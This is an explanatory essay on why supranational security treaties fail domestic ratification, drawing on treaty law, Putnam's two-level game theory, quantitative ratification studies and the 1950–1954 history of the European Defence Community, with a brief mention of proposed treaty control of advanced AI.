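# Why supranational security treaties fail domestic ratification, and what this implies for binding control of dangerous technology

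## Signature, ratification and supranational authority

In October 1950 the French government proposed a European army that would include German units and serve under a single European authority. Most Western governments accepted the plan, but in August 1954 the French National Assembly refused to ratify the resulting treaty. The refusal caused consternation in Western Europe and the United States, according to *The failure of the European Defence Community (EDC)* (2016), a short history from CVCE, a documentation centre in Luxembourg.

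The European Defence Community (EDC) is the best-known attempt at a supranational security treaty, one that places armies or weapons under a common authority whose decisions bind the member states. Diplomats discussed a similar arrangement for atomic materials in the 1940s, and some researchers now propose one for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Any such treaty must be ratified domestically after it is signed, which is the step at which the EDC failed.

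### From an agreed text to a treaty in force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the international rules on making treaties. States first adopt the text. Every state that took part in drafting it must consent, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it.

Signature, the next step, can bind a state by itself if the negotiating states meant it to, but governments nearly always sign treaties about armies or weapons "subject to ratification". In that case, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signature only authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process. The interval after signature gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

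Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty binds itself to it. Two parties exchange signed instruments of ratification, but if there are many parties, each deposits its instrument with a depositary, a government or organisation that handles the treaty's paperwork. Strictly, a parliament only authorises ratification, though newspapers often write that it "ratified" a treaty. A government with that authorisation can still withhold the instrument.

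Even after a state deposits its ratification, the treaty may not take effect for some time. A treaty enters into force on the terms it sets or, if it sets none, once every negotiating state has agreed to be bound. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Under conditions like these, one parliament can block a treaty for every state. Once a treaty is in force, a party can no longer use its domestic law to excuse a failure to comply, so a legislator with a constitutional objection has good reason to raise it before ratification.

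### What a signature obliges a state to do meanwhile

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it does not have to carry it out. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention only requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". Suppose two states sign an agreement to place their stocks of some weapon under joint control. Neither has to hand over its stock before ratifying, but a government that sold its whole stock abroad the week after signing would probably breach Article 18, because it would have nothing left to place under joint control.

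The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States did this in 2002 by sending the United Nations a letter about the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A defeat in parliament does not automatically end the duty, because the government may leave its signature in place and hope that a later parliament will approve the treaty.

A state that has ratified and is waiting for the others owes the same restraint, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". Nobody has fixed how long that is, and the EDC itself has lately become the test case. A group of jurists called ALCIDE wants Italy and France to ratify the 1952 treaty now, on the theory that the ratifications by Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg still stand. Two of its members, Federico Fabbrini and Franz Mayer, hold that a state must revoke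 its consent explicitly. The legal scholar Robert Schütze replied to them in Verfassungsblog's *Again, the European Defence Community Is Dead, Let It Rest in Peace* (2026). He asks whether ten years counts as undue delay, or seventy, or two hundred, and then argues that the answer doesn't matter, because in 1954 the same states put a different defence treaty in the EDC's place. His point about replacement looks the stronger one, since it does not depend on counting years. (The Vienna Convention covers only treaties concluded after it took effect in 1980, so both sides have to treat its articles as a statement of older custom.)

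### Supranational and intergovernmental bodies

A body is supranational if it can bind a member that voted against a decision. It is intergovernmental if each member government keeps a veto or can stay outside any decision it dislikes. Scholars often add other marks of supranational authority, such as officials who take no instructions from national governments, or rules that apply directly to firms and citizens. These usually accompany the power to outvote a member, which is the part a government has to defend at home.

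The test applies to decisions more than to institutions. In the Council of the European Union, ministers can outvote a member state on many questions of trade and industry, and that state must comply, but decisions on defence generally require unanimity. The United Nations Security Council's binding decisions apply to every UN member, including elected Council members that voted against them. But any of the five permanent members can block a decision, so the Security Council works as an intergovernmental body for those five and as a supranational one for all other members.

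The European Defence Community (EDC) was to be strongly supranational. It was to have its own executive, the Commissariat, modelled on the body that already ran the coal and steel industries of the same six countries, and Article 9 of its treaty generally prohibited national armies. In the Franco-German Defence and Security Council, by contrast, the two governments consult and try to bring their strategies closer together, and neither can overrule the other. Verfassungsblog's comparison of the two arrangements is useful because the phrase "European defence integration" loosely covers both and hides this difference.

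Whether a treaty is intergovernmental or supranational affects what a parliament approves. With an intergovernmental treaty, legislators can read the obligations and know that their own government must agree to any new ones. With a supranational treaty, they also accept future decisions, some of which their government may oppose. Bodies without supranational authority can still do a great deal. NATO works by consensus and has mattered far more to European defence than most bodies that can outvote a member.

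### Who votes, and by what majority

International law leaves domestic approval of treaties almost entirely to each state. The four states that matter most for the cases and proposals discussed later have quite different rules.

| State | Who approves | Ordinary majority | Further hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Both houses of parliament, by passing a law | More votes for than against | If the treaty conflicts with the constitution, an amendment first: three-fifths of the two houses sitting together, or a referendum |
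| Germany | The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) taking part, by passing a law | More votes for than against in the Bundestag | If the constitution stands in the way, an amendment: two-thirds of both chambers |
| United States | The Senate alone | Two-thirds of senators present and voting | A simple majority can attach conditions beforehand |
| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | More than half of all its members | Approval by the government, and for vital matters a report to the Communist Party leadership, before conclusion |

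The French row describes the constitution of 1958. The constitution in force in 1954 also required a law, but an ordinary majority could pass it, so the EDC did not fail because of an unusually high threshold in France. West Germany faced a higher threshold and met it. As Verfassungsblog recounts, it amended its constitution in 1954 to make EDC membership lawful, and an amendment needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers. This is a reason to be careful about explaining these votes by the threshold alone.

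The American rule is the most demanding of the four for an ordinary treaty. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must be in favour, so 34 can block it. The U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* traces the rule to the Continental Congress, where a treaty needed the support of nine of the thirteen states. Delegates from small states favoured giving the Senate this power because each state counted equally there. The House of Representatives has no vote on a treaty, though it may have one on the laws and money needed to carry it out. The Senate passes a resolution of ratification, and the President then decides whether to ratify the treaty.

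In China, much of the political control over a treaty comes before signature. Under the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the State Council, which is the central government, approves the Chinese draft before negotiation, and again if the talks change it substantially. After signature, the State Council examines the treaty and sends it to the Standing Committee, which acts for the full congress between its yearly sessions. The President then ratifies the treaty in accordance with the committee's decision. Regulations from 2022 also require treaties that touch vital national interests to go to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them. Open defeat after signature is therefore much less likely than in Washington, but signature does not guarantee ratification.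 China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 and has never ratified it.

### Four outcomes that people call failure

Outright rejection is the easiest form of ratification failure to recognise. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the test ban treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. But rejection is not always final. Ten years later the treaty was on a list of 17 that the Obama administration wanted the Senate to approve, according to Opinio Juris' *Comparing Obama and Bush's Treaty Priorities* (2009).

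That was possible because treaties, unlike bills, do not lapse when a Congress ends. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty goes back to the Committee on Foreign Relations and stays there if the committee does nothing. The chairman decides whether and when to hold a hearing, as *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (2014) points out, so a single senator can keep a treaty off the floor for years. The committee's list has entries going back to the Congress of 1949 to 1951. This indefinite postponement needs no vote and leaves nobody on record as an opponent. The Senate also has a formal motion "to postpone indefinitely", but that needs a two-thirds vote and disposes of the treaty for good. Governments postpone treaties too. The Obama letter named a further 12 on which the administration wanted no action for the time being,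 including the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, then forty years old.

Governments sometimes avoid a ratification vote they expect to lose. A President who thinks the Senate is hostile to a treaty may never submit it, which *Treaty Power*, a commentary on the constitutional clause, describes as letting the treaty die. A President may also submit a treaty and then pull back, as Jimmy Carter did with the second strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union. He asked the Senate to delay its debate in January 1980, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and the vote never took place.

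Withdrawal and postponement make the record of votes misleading. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* notes that the Senate approves most of the treaties it receives, but Presidents choose which treaties to send, Senate leaders choose which to bring to a vote, and both can usually predict the result. The high approval rate therefore reflects their choices, and it gives little idea of how the Senate would have voted on treaties that Presidents held back for fear of defeat.

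The hardest outcome to spot is approval with conditions that remove the treaty's main obligation. A reservation is a statement a state makes when ratifying a treaty to exclude or change part of it for itself. The US Senate can attach one by simple majority but needs two-thirds for final approval, so opponents too few to be sure of defeating a treaty may find enough allies to weaken it. Supporters must then decide whether the weakened treaty is worth having. Many conditions are harmless, and some only record how the Senate reads a clause. Each should be judged by whether the state must still do the main thing the treaty was for.

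The Vienna Convention forbids reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, but enforcement depends largely on the other states, and a state that does not object within twelve months is normally taken to have accepted the reservation. Reservations are also reciprocal. If a state joins an inspection treaty but keeps inspectors out of its military laboratories, the other parties may keep that state's inspectors out of theirs. The rules are stricter for the treaties at issue here. A reservation to an international organisation's founding treaty normally needs the consent of the organisation's competent organ, and if a few states have agreed to a treaty only on condition that all of it applies to all of them, every party must accept the reservation. A parliament voting on a treaty like the EDC therefore has less room to approve it with reservations, and its choice is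 closer to a plain yes or no.

### Dual-use technology and inspection at home

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Uranium enrichment is the standard example. Most power reactors run on uranium containing about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, while weapons designers want around 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both if the operator rearranges them and runs the material through for longer. Many chemicals are also dual-use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is one step away from mustard gas.

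A treaty cannot ban technology that also has civilian uses without giving up the civilian benefit, so it has to permit the equipment and forbid a use of it, which makes checking intrusive. Satellites can count missile silos, and the American and Soviet governments relied largely on satellites to check their first strategic arms agreements in 1972. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent. But an enrichment plant making reactor fuel can look much the same from above as one making bomb material, so somebody has to go inside and measure what flows through the pipes. Remote monitoring and purchase records help, but usually as a supplement to on-site inspectors.

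Inspectors need a right of entry, often to private factories, and a government may have to change its law to grant one. In several countries, an agreement that requires such a change must go to the legislature. The French constitution requires a law before the government can ratify a treaty that alters legislation, and the German constitution has a similar rule for treaties on matters of federal legislation. Under a 1990 law passed by China's NPC Standing Committee, the committee itself decides on any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law. An American President has more latitude because he can conclude some agreements as executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate as treaties. Elsewhere, a government that wants inspections strict enough to control a dual-use technology will usually need its legislature's approval.

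## How a vote at home limits what can be agreed abroad

A government that needs its legislature's approval has to negotiate with the vote in mind. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a game played at two tables. A national leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and faces the party leaders, ministries, interest groups and legislators who have to accept the result at the other. The deal has to be the same at both tables, and a concession that makes sense abroad may be ruinous at home.

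Putnam uses "ratification" more loosely than lawyers do. He counts any domestic decision that a deal depends on, including a trade union's willingness to go along with an austerity programme. For formal votes, his theory depends mainly on the restriction that legislators can only vote the text up or down. If they change it, their government has to go back to its partners, so a change amounts to a rejection unless every other party accepts it. A legislator therefore compares the treaty with the fallback outcome, meaning whatever will happen if the treaty fails, rather than with a better treaty that somebody could have negotiated.

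### Win-sets

A legislature's win-set is the set of agreements that would win the required vote. Two governments can conclude a treaty only if their win-sets overlap. Putnam uses the Falkland Islands as an example of win-sets that did not overlap. British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements before the 1982 war, but domestic politics in London or Buenos Aires blocked each one.

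Small win-sets also raise the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep a promise but can't get the approval it needs at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. Voluntary defection is when a government breaks a promise out of self-interest. The threat of retaliation may deter that, but it does little to change the behavior of a government that has lost a vote. Partners can't always tell which kind of defection they are facing, and a government that has changed its mind has a strong incentive to blame its parliament.

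A difficult parliament can help a negotiator, though. While negotiating the Panama Canal treaties in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. The other side can push a negotiator further when his win-set looks larger. Putnam notes that a dictator's envoys are therefore less able to plead domestic opposition than a democracy's.

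Citing a hostile legislature to win concessions may work less well when a country does it repeatedly. In 2015 Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, argued that repeated failures to ratify reduce US leverage, because partners stop making concessions to a country they expect to stay out. They quote a former State Department legal adviser who said that partners had "no confidence" in the executive's ability to get a controversial treaty through the Senate. The quote is one official's testimony, and the paper's statistics do not measure concessions, but the argument fits Putnam's point about credibility. A negotiator who cites a hostile Senate also needs the other side to believe that the Senate will pass some agreement.

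### One hundred legislators

In a simple numerical example, a treaty's depth runs from 0 to 1, where depth means how far the treaty makes a state act differently from how it would have acted without it. Each of 100 legislators votes for the treaty if its depth is within their limit, which is 0.01 for the most cautious, 0.02 for the next, and so on up to 1.00.

A treaty of depth 0.50 gets 51 votes, from the legislators with tolerances from 0.50 to 1.00. Each extra 0.01 of depth loses one vote, so a treaty of depth 0.34 gets 67. The win-set therefore extends to a depth of 0.50 under a simple majority but only to 0.34 under a two-thirds rule.

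Suppose this country's foreign partner wants a deep treaty and will accept nothing below 0.30. Under a simple majority, the two governments can settle anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50, and the partner can press for the top of that range. Under a two-thirds rule, the range shrinks to between 0.30 and 0.34, which helps the home government if it prefers a shallow treaty. But if the partner insists on 0.40, the two-thirds rule prevents any agreement, because only 61 legislators would vote yes, enough for a simple majority but six short of two-thirds.

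The government might then offer a side payment, a concession outside the treaty such as money for weapons. If the payment raises every legislator's tolerance by 0.10, the legislator whose limit was 0.30 now accepts 0.40, and the treaty passes with 71 votes.

Raising the tolerance of all one hundred legislators by 0.10 takes 10 units of persuasion, but the government needs only six more votes. It can win them by raising the six legislators with tolerances from 0.34 to 0.39 up to 0.40, which takes 0.21 units in total. Putnam makes the same point in general terms, arguing that a side payment matters for the votes it adds, whatever its value to the country as a whole. Jimmy Carter's White House, for example, offered public works projects to senators who were wavering over the Panama Canal. In practice the government will have to offer well over the minimum, since firm supporters who can pass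 for waverers may receive side payments too.

Events can also rescue the same treaty. Legislators' tolerance depends on the fallback outcome, because they will accept more depth if they fear what follows a rejection. If a rival state starts to rearm, for example, each legislator might accept another 0.10 of depth rather than face the rival without a treaty. The count would then again be 71, without any payments.

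A fading threat has the opposite effect. If the rival calms down before the vote and every tolerance drops by 0.05, the government that bought its way to 71 votes gets only 66, one short of passing the treaty.

| What changes | Votes for a treaty of depth 0.40 | Simple majority (51) | Two-thirds (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | Passes | Fails |
| Side payment adds 0.10 to every tolerance | 71 | Passes | Passes |
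| Worse fallback outcome adds 0.10 | 71 | Passes | Passes |
| Side payment adds 0.10, fading threat removes 0.05 | 66 | Passes | Fails |
| Fading threat removes 0.11, no side payment | 50 | Fails | Fails |

As the last row shows, a treaty that needs only a simple majority is easier to ratify, but it can still be rejected, as happened in France in 1954.

The example assumes for simplicity that every tolerance moves by the same amount, but Putnam expects people and countries to differ a good deal in how much they lose without an agreement. Most citizens of a large, self-sufficient country such as the United States lose little when a negotiation fails, so he expects such countries to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they make.

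The example of the one hundred legislators also assumes that they disagree only about how deep is too deep. In 1919, some Americans opposed the Treaty of Versailles as too harsh on the defeated powers, and others as too lenient. This kind of disagreement can help a negotiator. Putnam imagines two possible deals, A and B. Forty-five per cent of voters accept only A, 45 per cent accept only B, and the remaining 10 per cent prefer B but would take either over nothing. Either deal would pass with 55 per cent. If 90 per cent accepted only A, B could never pass, and the negotiator would have fewer deals to choose from abroad. A divided country can therefore sometimes ratify a treaty. Putnam thinks disputes over arms treaties are usually about how much to risk for better terms, which is closer to the example of the one hundred legislators than to Versailles.

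### What legislators know about the treaty

Putnam notes in a footnote that negotiators who knew what every legislator would accept would never sign a treaty that was sure to fail. His theory can therefore explain a lost vote only if someone was badly informed. He attributes the ignorance mostly to the negotiators, who tend to misread the other country's politics.

In a 1997 book, the political scientist Helen Milner placed more of the uncertainty with legislators. The government knows what it negotiated, but legislators can only guess at the consequences of a long text. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) summarises her finding that ratification is most likely to fail when domestic preferences diverge and some domestic actors know more than others. Legislators can partly make up for knowing less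 by watching whether "endorsers", informed groups such as an industry association or the military command, support the treaty.

In the example of the one hundred legislators, the result can depend on who endorses the treaty. Suppose the treaty has a depth of 0.30, which 71 of them would accept, but they think it is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.50 and vote on the average, 0.40. Only 61 vote yes, so the treaty fails under a two-thirds rule even though enough legislators would accept its actual depth. If a group that has studied the text and would accept nothing deeper than 0.34 then endorses the treaty, legislators can rule out 0.50, and 71 vote yes. Support from an enthusiast who would accept anything up to 0.80 changes no votes, because he would endorse the treaty at either depth. A useful endorser is therefore someone whose views are close to those of the wavering legislators, which often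 means someone with a reputation for scepticism. Such people can demand something in return for their support, and research on hawks and doves in arms control suggests that some presidents have to give more than others.

Milner's other theme is divided government, which usually means that one party holds the executive and another controls the legislature. She treats it as a matter of degree, based on how far the legislature's preferences are from the government's. As that gap widens, fewer of the treaties the government would like to sign can pass. In the same year, she and Peter Rosendorff accepted that negotiators can to some extent use such divisions to win concessions, as Putnam had argued. An American President usually needs votes from the other party to reach the two-thirds required in the Senate, so some of this difficulty remains even when his own party has a majority there.

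### Good compliance with shallow treaties

If legislatures filter out deep treaties, the treaties that survive should be easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) used similar reasoning in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* to challenge a then popular view of international regulation. Supporters of that view had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties, with little enforcement, and concluded that managing compliance problems better mattered more for future cooperation than penalties did.

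Downs and colleagues accepted most of the description but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states often comply because they have written treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A government that has already decided to close its coal plants can fully comply with a treaty to close them, but its compliance is no evidence of how it would treat a commitment that was hard to keep. Deeper treaties give each state more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement.

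A deep treaty requires states to act very differently than they would have without it, which loses votes at home. The inspections and penalties that keep it working may lose more. One weakness of this argument is that depth is very hard to measure, because nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty. A critic can therefore call almost any successful treaty shallow after the fact. A shallow treaty may also be worth having if it stops a later government from changing course. Still, a high compliance rate across all treaties is poor evidence that states would comply with one that put their weapons under common control.

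### Studies of many treaties

Spilker and Koubi then tested whether countries are less likely to ratify demanding treaties. They studied 220 environmental treaties, open in principle to every country, and about 160 countries from 1950 to 2000. Each country counted as one observation per treaty per year until it ratified, which gave 538,036 observations. They used logistic regression to estimate what raised or lowered the odds of ratification in a given year. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of these features: specific targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for disputes. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases has all three, while the climate convention it was based on has only the disputes procedure and so counts as "soft".

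The odds of ratification were almost 24 per cent lower for hard treaties than for soft ones. The absolute difference is small, about 0.1 percentage points a year, because countries ratified in fewer than 1 per cent of the observations. The need for legislative approval made no detectable difference in itself, but where a supermajority was required, the odds were about a third lower (a coefficient of −0.39) than where the government can ratify alone. The United States alone does not account for this result. The predicted probability of ratification more than doubles when a treaty is soft rather than hard and needs only a simple majority rather than a supermajority.

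Among the control variables, treaties that promised technical or financial assistance to developing countries had odds of ratification roughly 70 per cent higher than treaties without it, as one would expect if assistance works like a side payment. The largest effect came from the number of countries that had already ratified a treaty. Going from the lowest to the highest number raised the yearly probability that another country would ratify by about ten percentage points. Some of this effect may reflect the treaties themselves, since popular treaties attract ratifications for many reasons.

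These numbers probably don't carry over very far to treaties on armies and weapons. Spilker and Koubi admit that they measured the precision of an obligation, which is not the same as its depth, since a treaty can set an exact target that everybody has already met. They also had to apply the voting rules of 2007 to the whole half-century. And they expect their findings to hold less well where parties can punish a violation in kind, which is easier with arms than with pollution because a state can respond to another's rearmament by rearming itself. The direction of the effects is useful, but a forecast about an arms treaty should not use the 24 per cent figure.

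Kelley and Pevehouse studied one country, the United States, in more detail. They collected 352 multilateral treaties that it had signed and that required Senate approval. They then analyzed the period from 1967 with survival models, which estimate how long something takes to happen. Presidents sent 320 of the treaties to the Senate, on average 1.8 years after signing, and the Senate then took another two years on average. The United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the treaties it had signed.

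Their explanation is that time is scarce. A treaty competes with domestic bills for the President's effort and for hours on the Senate floor, and bills do more to win elections. "Treaties don't have a constituency," a State Department official told them. Even a minority too small to defeat a treaty can use up floor time by drawing out the debate. Senators can vote to limit debate, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they may then still spend up to 30 hours on amendments, reservations and the treaty itself. This helps to explain why the Senate has still not approved the Law of the Sea convention, which Bill Clinton sent to it in 1994. At times more than two-thirds of senators have supported the convention, enough to put it inside Putnam's win-set.

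The statistics mostly fit. Treaties that needed new domestic laws spent about 40 per cent longer in the Senate, as did treaties in years without a presidential election, when there is more chance of passing ordinary bills. Treaties also took nearly 40 per cent longer when the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee was more conservative by one standard deviation. Kelley and Pevehouse translate each of the first two effects into six extra years, but they calculate that for a human rights treaty under a Republican President, and human rights treaties are by far the slowest kind, so the percentages are safer figures to use.

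Kelley and Pevehouse found that Presidents took longer to send treaties to the Senate when their own party held more seats in Congress, contrary to what the usual account of divided government suggests. If the party's share rose from 35 to 50 per cent, the predicted delay grew by nearly three years. They reason that a President with a friendly Congress uses the opportunity to pass domestic laws. Their finding is compatible with Milner's, because Milner studied whether an agreement can win approval and they measured how soon a President asks for it. But it does mean that a friendly legislature does not guarantee quick ratification.

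Reservations have attracted less study. A 2003 article by David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman examined how the Senate handles treaties, and Kelley and Pevehouse cite it as finding that conservatives are more likely to add reservations. Among the one hundred legislators, the treaty is six votes short at a depth of 0.40. A simple majority could attach a reservation that cuts the depth to 0.34, and 67 legislators would then approve the treaty. To form that majority, the 39 opponents would need only 12 supporters who prefer a weaker treaty to none. The foreign partner, which had insisted on 0.40, would still have to accept the change.

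### Treaties missing from the record

All of these studies examine only treaties that somebody thought worth drafting, which distorts what they can show. If governments in the example of the one hundred legislators knew every tolerance exactly, a government that needed a two-thirds majority would sign nothing deeper than 0.34, and one that needed a simple majority would sign nothing deeper than 0.50. Every treaty they signed would pass. A researcher who compared the votes would conclude that neither a treaty's depth nor the size of the required majority affects ratification, even though the two together determine which treaties governments sign here.

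Real governments sometimes misjudge the vote count, so some treaties fail and the effects become visible, though they are probably smaller than they would be if governments submitted treaties at random. Even a recorded defeat can mislead, because, as Putnam mentions, a negotiator may submit an agreement to lose on purpose and prove to the other side that he needs better terms.

Researchers can recover some of the missing treaties. No list existed of treaties that the United States had signed but the President had not sent to the Senate, so Kelley and Pevehouse built one from several treaty databases and had the State Department check it. They found the 32 treaties that never left the executive branch. They also tested whether the President's choice of which treaties to send had skewed their estimates for the Senate, and found no sign that it had. But the test covers only that choice, and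 treaties that negotiators abandoned or the government declined to sign are still missing from the data.

The earlier step of signing a treaty can matter a great deal. The United States joined 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the following decade, according to *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice*. Kelley and Pevehouse's data show that signatures fell too. The United States signed at least four such treaties every year through 2003, but only one in each of three later years and none in 2008. The Senate cannot vote down a treaty the United States has not signed, so Senate votes alone may not explain the decline, though the expectation of Senate opposition may be one reason for the drop in signatures.

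Spilker and Koubi avoid some of this because they count every country that could have joined a treaty, including those that never signed. But they cannot distinguish a government that chose not to join from one that lost a ratification vote. Diplomats also wrote all 220 treaties in the study hoping that countries would ratify them, so the deepest proposals are missing from the data.

Treaties that place armies or weapons under a common authority are among those that demand the deepest commitments, and these samples contain the fewest cases of that kind. The direct evidence comes from the few that governments signed and exposed to a vote. These cases are unusual almost by definition, because in each one the government misjudged its legislature, saw opinion turn after signing, or decided that the treaty was worth risking a likely defeat.

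## The European Defence Community, 1950 to 1954

French ministers signed the European Defence Community treaty in May 1952 without knowing whether the National Assembly would accept it, and the Assembly did not decide for another 27 months. Some of the difficulty came from the original proposal, which the French government had drafted in a few weeks in response to an American demand.

### The Pleven Plan

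North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and many people in Western capitals feared that Germany, also divided, would be next. In an essay on the EDC, the historian Harold James quotes the West German Chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, telling the US High Commissioner that Korea was "a dress rehearsal". By James's count, 14 Western divisions in Europe faced 180 from the Eastern bloc. Much of the French army was in Indochina. In September the US government asked its allies to let West Germany, which had no army, supply troops for the defence of Western Europe.

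German troops had left Paris only six years earlier, and the French government did not want a German army. But it depended on American money and could hardly refuse outright. That spring Jean Monnet, who ran the French planning office, had devised the Schuman Plan, which put coal and steel under a common authority. He got round the problem by applying the same design to soldiers, and the Prime Minister, René Pleven, announced the scheme on 24 October 1950.

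The Pleven Plan proposed a European army of about 100,000 men with a common budget. It would combine battalions from different countries, so that Germans would serve in it without forming a German division. West Germany would have no defence ministry, while France and the other members could keep national forces outside the scheme. A single commissioner would run the army, and the historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol thinks the commissioner would very probably have been French.

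Nobody had worked out the plan's details. In *An Uncommon Community*, a doctoral thesis based on French, US and British archives, Dwan (1996) finds that French officials cared most about winning American support and gave serious thought to the treaty's contents only after they had signed it. Monnet won over the senior Americans in Europe, including Dwight Eisenhower, then NATO's new Supreme Commander, and used their backing to commit his own government. Dwan cites this as an example of Putnam's two-level game, but Monnet was using it to win over ministers and officials, and the Assembly did not decide on the treaty until much later.

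### What the six governments signed

The US Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952) describes a community "supranational in character" with common institutions, common forces and a common budget. Its executive, the Commissariat, would have nine members, no more than two from any one country, and none could take instructions from a government. They would make binding decisions by majority vote. The Commissariat would also draw up the defence budget for all six countries, order weapons, and license arms production, which under one clause included work with atomic materials.

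A Council of ministers from the member states would supervise the Commissariat. The EDC would share the Assembly and Court of the coal and steel community. The Assembly could dismiss the whole Commissariat by a two-thirds vote, and the Court would hear disputes.

Article 10 made large exceptions to Article 9's ban on national armies. A member could keep troops for its overseas territories, for occupation duty in Berlin and Austria, and for guarding its head of state. Some naval forces were also exempt, and the treaty did not cover police. In practice, France would have had two armies, a national one for the empire and a share of a European one at home.

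If war broke out in a French colony, France could have taken back some of its contingents from the European forces only if NATO's Supreme Commander, an American general, agreed. Article 18 put the European forces at his disposal as soon as they were ready and gave him full command in wartime. West Germany would therefore have supplied troops to a NATO commander without being a member of NATO.

The Council could overrule a member government. A simple majority was enough unless the treaty specified otherwise. For harder questions, the treaty weighted votes by each state's contribution, and for the first years it fixed the weights at 3 each for France, Germany and Italy, 2 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 1 for Luxembourg. A qualified majority required two-thirds of these 14 votes, or the votes of any five states. Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands together had 10 votes, so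 they could carry such a decision against France.

The governments kept a veto over much of what mattered to them. The Council had to be unanimous to change the size or structure of the forces or the rules for recruitment, to issue directives to the Commissariat, and to approve senior promotions. This made the treaty less supranational than its first article suggests, though deputies who disliked it could still point out that the Commissariat was free to act wherever the Council had issued no directive.

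After the first years, each state's voting weight would depend on the money and troops it contributed. France would therefore lose votes by sending soldiers to Indochina, a risk Germany did not face because it had no colonies.

The treaty also treated Germany much better than the Pleven Plan had. Article 6 ruled out discrimination among the members. The largest single-nationality units were now roughly the size of a division, and James gives the planned numbers as 14 French, 12 German and 12 Italian out of 43. Germany was to have a defence ministry, and the nine-member Commissariat had replaced the single commissioner. German negotiators had insisted on equal treatment, and their position was strong because the Americans wanted German soldiers soon and in units that could fight. Mourlon-Druol gives the loss of the discriminatory clauses as one of three reasons for the French refusal. Deputies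 who had accepted the idea in 1950 as a way of containing Germany now had to vote on an army in which Germany would be France's equal.

### Four approvals and a long wait

The Bundestag approved the treaty on 19 March 1953, according to CVCE's document collection *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*. Six weeks later Bavaria's Minister President, Hans Ehard, complained on the radio about slow progress in the Bundesrat. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives debated the treaty in November 1953 and the Senate in March 1954. By late spring 1954 Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had approved it. Étienne Deschamps's short history, also titled *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*, recounts that Italy was ready to approve it too, but its government preferred to see what France did first.

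Support for a European army in the French parliament had weakened since the Pleven Plan. In the election of June 1951 the Socialists lost votes, and the Mouvement républicain populaire (MRP), the Christian Democratic party most attached to European unity, lost many of its seats. A large group of Gaullists, who opposed the European army, entered the Assembly. Mourlon-Druol gives this as another of his reasons, and it helps explain the difference between 1950 and 1954. But Antoine Pinay's government signed the treaty eleven months after the election, when the new Assembly had already set conditions for any ratification and ministers could see how many deputies had declared their opposition.

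Pinay did not bring the treaty to a vote. His successor, René Mayer, submitted the ratification bill to the Assembly on 29 January 1953. The day before, the French Foreign Ministry produced a detailed note on how the EDC might affect France's position in the world. CVCE files the note among the documents of the treaty's opponents. Robert Schuman, who had signed the treaty as Foreign Minister, had just lost that post. Dwan calls the ministry's behaviour in these months a revolt.

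Mayer then asked the other five governments for additional protocols, partly to protect the unity of the French army and to keep France's voting weight from falling when it sent troops overseas. French governments later added other conditions. They wanted a settlement over the Saar, a coal-mining region that France had separated from Germany after the war, and progress towards a political authority to supervise the European army, which the Community's Assembly had to study under Article 38 of the treaty. Above all, they wanted Britain involved in the defence plan.

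Britain supported the EDC without joining it. Many French deputies feared being left alone in the Community with a Germany that might soon be the stronger partner, and a British army on the continent would have eased that fear. In April 1954 the British government announced what it was prepared to commit to the Community, and two days later President Eisenhower made a statement on American relations with it. These concessions met demands that French governments had been making for over a year, but they stopped short of British membership.

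The Americans also used threats. In December 1953 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, warned that if the EDC failed, the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy, which Europeans took to mean that American troops might leave. Deschamps thinks the pressure mostly irritated French deputies, who did not like being told what to do, although in theory such a threat should win votes by making the outcome of rejection worse. Dulles himself had begun to worry by June 1954, when he told a National Security Council meeting that the administration's "tough policy" was losing popularity, especially in Europe (Armitage 2005, *Echoes for Today*).

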